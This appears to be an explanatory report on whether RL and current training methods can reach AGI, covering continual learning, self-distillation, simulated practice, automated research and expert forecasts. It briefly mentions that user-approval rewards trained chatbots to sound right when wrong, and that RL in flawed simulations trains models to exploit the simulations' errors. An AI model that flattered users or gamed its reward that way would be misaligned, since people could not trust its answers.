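Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the 2023 dialogue between the sceptic and the believer, has since argued for this second view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that laboratories were paying for RL environments that taught models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel reasoned that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job in the same way, and that AGI was not close if they weren't.

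Spending is only a loose guide to what a company believes, since an AI company might pay for its models to practise Excel because it wants a better product next spring, whatever it expects in five years. Patel also conceded that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, and share the result with every user, but he thought people underrated how much of a job is specific to one company. A biologist at a dinner had described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But each biology laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a separate training programme for each small task like this.

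Suppose it costs $1 million to teach a model a skill through RL. That is 10 cents per user if 10 million people use the skill, but $200,000 per user if only five biologists in one laboratory do. The biologists may also prepare their slides differently next year, which could make the trained skill outdated.

Patel also rejected the explanation that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI worker could read a firm's whole message history in minutes. If models were as capable as knowledge workers, companies would already be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on them. The absence of such spending was good evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't replace office workers, but it doesn't show that what they lacked was the ability to learn. An agent that failed a fifth of its tasks would also be hard to sell, even for a job that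 never changed.

### Sutskever, Silver and Sutton

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a different diagnosis when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He thought the basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people do. He likened today's models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

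If Sutskever is right, giving a model a longer memory won't be enough, because it could store everything that happened at work and still generalize from it incorrectly. The RL experiments on small models partly support his view, because those models failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against it, at least for subjects where a proof can be checked.

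David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in their 2025 essay on an "era of experience" that AI was getting close to the limit of what it could learn from human data. They expected future agents to learn from years of continuous experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate, instead of a rater's opinion of an answer. They still saw a role for human data. One of their main examples was AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more through RL.

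In July 2026, Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The company aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders called synthetic data "a big mistake". They based this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep correcting. Sutton estimated that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

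Sutton's proposed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill that takes many small actions, such as getting to the airport. The agent picks out features of the world that matter to it, sets itself the problem of controlling each one, and learns an option that solves it. It also learns a model that predicts where each option leads, so it can plan in large steps. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, quotes a talk in which Sutton said such a model should be able to answer questions such as whether one would be happy after taking a certain job. He admitted in the same talk that it isn't yet possible to build OaK, and that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

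Sutton's criticisms of language models vary in strength. He is right that most of them stop learning at release. According to 钟 (2026), *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, he also says that they imitate well but can't really explore or discover anything. This second claim was already doubtful in July and became untenable in November, when models proved theorems that nobody had proved before. His blanket rejection of synthetic data doesn't fit the experiments in which rephrased text made pre-training several times faster. It is more convincing as a warning about agents that practise only in simulations.

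### The reply from supporters of current methods

Dario Amodei told Patel in a February 2026 interview that continual learning might not be a barrier. He expected models to get most of what a worker needs from the broad knowledge gained in pre-training, generalisation from RL and learning within a long context. He pointed out that a million tokens already takes a person days to read. He was about 90% confident that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and his hunch was one to three years.

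Magic makes a narrower claim. It expects pre-training, RL and long context to be enough for coding agents that outperform people and for AI research that runs without human involvement. This covers AI research but not the rest of the economy, so it fits the weakest of the four meanings of "sufficient". Magic's published efficiency result also concerns only pre-training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, makes a broader claim, as suggested by the title of his Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

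Patel set out the reasoning behind this position in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before disputing it. Models may be only a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how quickly a model learns within a session, and RL has been improving that. New employees often take six months to become useful. If six months of work fitted into a model's context, the model could learn the job there without changing its parameters.

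The difficulty is that long contexts take a lot of memory. Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an older open model, which stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. By comparison, its 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, store only about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on. The model therefore stores about 35 million times as much per token in context, which may help explain why models learn so well from a few examples there.

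Suppose an office job generates 100,000 tokens of text a day. Over 125 working days, or about six months, one worker would generate 12.5 million tokens, which would take up 4 terabytes. If the model had to watch the job on video, 1,000 hours would take up 320 terabytes at Patel's figure of a million tokens an hour. Newer designs need much less memory per token, and Patel doesn't consider architecture the main obstacle. But storage costs grow with every worker and every month, whereas training costs are shared across workers.

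Models can also keep records outside their context. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes "recursive language models", which keep material in a running program and call other models to work on parts of it. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner write advice for the next. Notes should work well for facts, such as which format a client wants, so the reply is strongest for jobs that a good handbook could teach. Notes are less likely to help with the biologist's slides, where even an expert might struggle to put the difference into words.

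Patel also suspects that RL on short tasks doesn't prepare models for long ones, and cites Amodei's remark that models may get worse if developers "train at a small context length" and then serve them at longer ones. Patel admits that this may be reading too much into the remark. It concerned the length of the text, and a model could handle long texts badly for reasons unrelated to planning. METR's measurements suggest that models have become much better at long tasks, though this may be partly because developers trained them on longer tasks.

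### What Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect

In September 2026 three researchers at smaller companies discussed the same question on Patel's podcast: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, whose explanation of why RL works so well appeared earlier; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked them for a technical reason why superintelligence might not exist in 2036.

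Millidge answered that models might master every benchmark and environment but never generalise well enough to cope with the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL was already generalising in practice, and later said that heavy regulation was a more likely cause than any technical limit. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after about a month. Models' weakest abilities, such as judgement and checking their own work, keep limiting them, and the cycle could repeat many more times.

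O'Neill had the most doubts about current methods. Chip performance improved smoothly for decades only because engineers kept making separate inventions. He thought language models had progressed in a similar way, with RL restoring the pace after gains from pre-training diminished. If the next step requires another invention, a model trained in today's RL environments may not be able to find it.

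张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, gives the forecasts they made at the end:

| Years until | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can work as a remote office employee | About 1, unevenly | 3 | 1, or 2 if it has to use a browser |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | 2 | 2 | 5 to 10 |
| AI beats top experts at all cognitive work | 3 to 4 | About 5 | 5 to 10 |

According to the article's introduction, all three expected the tenfold gain within two years, but O'Neill did not. He thought the limit was his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment, so faster coding would help him less. He also considered automated AI research practically equivalent to superintelligence, because so many tasks depend on continual learning and long contexts. Schulman thought AI research was one of the easier jobs for AI because it is largely code and mathematics. This disagreement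 about what research requires explains much of the difference between their dates.

### On-policy self-distillation

Some products already keep learning after release. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to code, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. According to O'Neill, the company also tests a new version of its Composer model about every five hours and deploys that version if it does better on internal benchmarks. All users get the same updates, because each user provides too little data for ordinary training.

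On-policy self-distillation is a proposed way to learn from a single session. In distillation, developers train one model to match another's predictions. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher can see the session. The procedure that Patel imagines would go roughly as follows:

1. The model works with a user for perhaps a week, with the whole session in its context.
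2. The user approves or rejects the result.
3. If the user approves, a copy of the model without the session, the student, attempts the same kind of work. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from its own attempts and not from someone else's.
4. A second copy, the teacher, has the session in view and calculates how probable each possible next token is at every point in the student's attempt.
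5. The training algorithm moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

One common measure of the gap between the two at a given token is:

gap = Σ p(student) × ln(p(student) / p(teacher))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the session showed that a company writes the day before the month. The student gives the right format a probability of 20% and the wrong one 80%, while the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. The gap is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83. When the session has no bearing on a token, the student and teacher give the same probabilities and the gap is zero. Most of the learning therefore happens on tokens where the session changes the model's predictions.

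Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, the teacher gives a signal at every token and doesn't need an automatic check. Training the model to predict the session's transcript would also give a signal at every token, but the model would mostly learn to recite what happened. As Patel notes, people don't get better at their jobs by remembering each day word for word.

One limit of the method is that the teacher's guidance is of little use for the rest of an attempt once the student has made an early mistake, although a teacher that rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards may fix this. A more basic limit is that the teacher can pass on only what it worked out during the session. If it drew a wrong conclusion that the user didn't notice, that conclusion ends up in the parameters. A user's approval is also the kind of reward that trained earlier chatbots to sound right even when they were wrong.

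The most serious problem may be catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. According to 张, O'Neill said that both ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation cause it after hundreds of small updates. RL preserves earlier abilities because it changes the parameters very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Patel had hoped that self-distillation would also preserve earlier abilities. O'Neill trains models for a living, so his experience deserves more weight here than Patel's expectation, though O'Neill was talking about current techniques.

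Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. But when he and his colleagues published the algorithm in 2024, they were mainly addressing a different problem, which is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things. Their networks were also tiny compared with a commercial language model.

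Millidge described a compromise that developers already use: they periodically start again with a new base model, because one trained indefinitely eventually stops improving. He and the others expected the time between new versions to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point continual learning would in effect be solved. If they are right, ordinary engineering improvements could achieve what Patel expects from a new method.

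### Practice in self-built simulations

Patel's more speculative proposal is "dreaming". A model that had observed a user's work would write a simulation of it, practise in it with RL, and keep the resulting changes to its parameters. For the biologist, it might generate thousands of artificial slides in the style of that laboratory's own, with known answers. The real examples would only need to be good enough to build the simulation.

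The best precedent is EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that could probably beat a human novice at an Atari video game after each had played for two hours. It needed little real experience but a lot of compute, because it also played through dozens of imagined moves for every real one. Games also have fixed rules that a network can learn quickly. The big world hypothesis has most force in settings like a law court, where a simulation would include the model's errors about judges and RL would train the model to exploit them.

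Dreaming should therefore work best where a model can check its simulation against reality. Models can already rebuild large programs, so copies of a company's software are a plausible place to start. Vedder proposes a similar cycle for robots, in which engineers build simulators from real scenes, train robots in them with RL, and send the robots back to the real world.

Cost is another obstacle, because dreaming gives up much of the advantage of shared training. A developer would have to spend compute on a single user's job, and Patel expects this to take a huge amount. It might be worth the expense for a large company's accounting system but not for five biologists, unless compute became much cheaper.

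### Would these methods add to RL or replace it?

Both of Patel's proposals, self-distillation and dreaming, would build on RL. Pre-training produced models that succeed often enough for RL to work, and Patel argues that RL has now produced agents competent enough to be sent into real workplaces. Self-distillation needs a teacher that can finish a week of work, which no base model can do. Dreaming also uses RL directly, as the method by which the model practices.

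Developers already use a method related to self-distillation alongside RL. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes this method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers train several specialist models, each with its own RL, and then train a single student to match all of them. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and the developers of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra adopted it. This shows that on-policy distillation works on large models as an addition to RL. It doesn't show that a model can learn lasting lessons from its own sessions, because the teachers are separate models with extra training.

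Lambert says that RL now generally takes more compute than pre-training and that developers run it across about a million environments. Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran RL on 10,500 chips for four weeks, so RL used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pre-training. By Patel's reasoning from December 2025, this continued heavy use of RL would mean that laboratories still don't expect models to learn on the job soon.

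If self-distillation worked well, it could eventually replace part of RL training. A developer wouldn't need to buy a simulated accounting department if its models learned from real ones. RL would then be a shorter stage that made agents good enough to start work. Sutton's OaK is the only proposal here that would replace the whole sequence of training stages, since its agents are supposed to learn everything from their own experience. No published result yet suggests that this would work for language.

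### Whether automated researchers would find the missing method

Supporters of current methods can also fall back on the most modest claim about RL, which is that it only has to produce AI systems good enough at research to find whatever is missing. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that systems already seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%".

Patel called this argument "super implausible" in December 2025. It assumes that a system without a child's ability to learn will find a general learning algorithm, which people have sought for most of a century. Patel compared it with the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. Patel again thought that laboratories' spending contradicted the argument, because an automated researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

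The analogy with a child is weaker than it looks. A researcher can engineer an ability without having it, and models have already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The important question is whether the missing method is something models can search for.

Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that there could "conceivably" be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 杨 adds that, in his account, AI already contributes ideas for pre-training algorithms. An agent can search for such advances because loss is a single number that researchers can measure on small models in hours. The agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that lower the loss. But a lower loss doesn't make a model learn after its release, so continual learning could still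 be missing even if Pachocki is right about 2027.

O'Neill said on the podcast that models are well suited to research with a clear objective, but that a change of paradigm often means choosing a new objective. Before GPT, DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. Alec Radford of OpenAI instead trained a model to predict the next token of a large body of text, and no benchmark of the time would have led an automated researcher to do that. Millidge thought an AI would have to keep proposing goals, pursuing them and judging the results for a long time without going off course. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Ryan Greenblatt* likewise warns that automated research would by default focus on what can be measured.

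A method for continual learning may be easier to find than O'Neill's example suggests, because researchers can measure whether it works. They could give a model a simulated job for a week, update its parameters, and test whether it does the second week's work better without getting worse at anything else. Simulated jobs are imperfect, but they would give research agents an objective. The argument from automated research is therefore fairly strong for a problem that people can already describe. It is much weaker for the problem Sutskever sees with generalisation, and weakest for an obstacle that nobody has noticed.

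The available figures show quick progress towards such researchers. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished by themselves rose from 23% to 46%, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). On the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's results, with β at 0.64, this rise means that the 50% time horizon grew about fivefold, doubling every three months, which is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. The estimate is crude because it assumes that β stayed the same, but it suggests that agents are improving at real research tasks about as fast as at METR's tasks, though the research tasks are harder for them. In almost all of these tasks, a person chose the objective.

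Patel took a different line in September 2026, telling O'Neill it would be odd if progress since 2012 continued for a few more years and stopped just short of overtaking human researchers. Chess programs improved steadily for decades, Patel noted, but took only a short time to go from always losing to experts to always beating them. As a podcast host, Patel may have been arguing a side for the sake of discussion, so this isn't necessarily a change of mind.

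### Surveys and the value of expert opinion

The most cited survey on this question comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics, so few had a company's product to defend.

The panel's survey is weak evidence about RL, however. The panel published its report in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek-R1, when respondents had seen very little of what RL on reasoning could do. Many of them could have taken "current approaches" to mean pre-training alone, and a respondent who expected RL to become one more training stage could have correctly answered "unlikely". AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, but it mainly asked when AI would reach various abilities, not which methods would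 get it there. Neither survey can show what researchers think after two years of rapid progress with RL.

Most of the named experts have money or reputation at stake. Amodei and Pachocki lead companies that have spent billions on the current methods. Sutskever and Sutton each founded a company to pursue other methods, and 钟 reports that Silver has too. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. Sutton held his view for decades before he founded his company, and may have founded it because of that view. Statements against the speaker's own interest, such as O'Neill's doubts about the methods he uses every day, are more informative.

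The experts' past forecasts are a better reason for caution. Schulman recalled that in OpenAI's early days, people felt that lowering the loss on text would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts made up so little of the loss. They expected to need a better objective, but next-token prediction worked. He also pointed out that the most important advances often came from generalisation that nobody had grounds to expect, such as when RL on checkable tasks carried over to tasks that are harder to check. McGrew expected reasoning to define 2025 while pre-training hit diminishing returns. That described OpenAI's year well, but pre-training recovered in 2026.

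Pachocki now expects advances sooner than he once did. He previously expected AI to do commercially valuable research by itself by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder. When GPT-5.5 came out, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Those improvements came within months, with GPT-6.2. He could see unreleased models, so his short-term forecasts deserve more trust than an outsider's, but that access helps less in predicting a discovery that nobody has made.

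Patel said that if he had been shown Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concluded that there was more to doing a job than he had realised. He expected to reach the same conclusion again in 2030, when models would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars but still lack some further ability. The same experience can support the opposite view, since developers overcame each earlier obstacle, usually by adding one more training stage.
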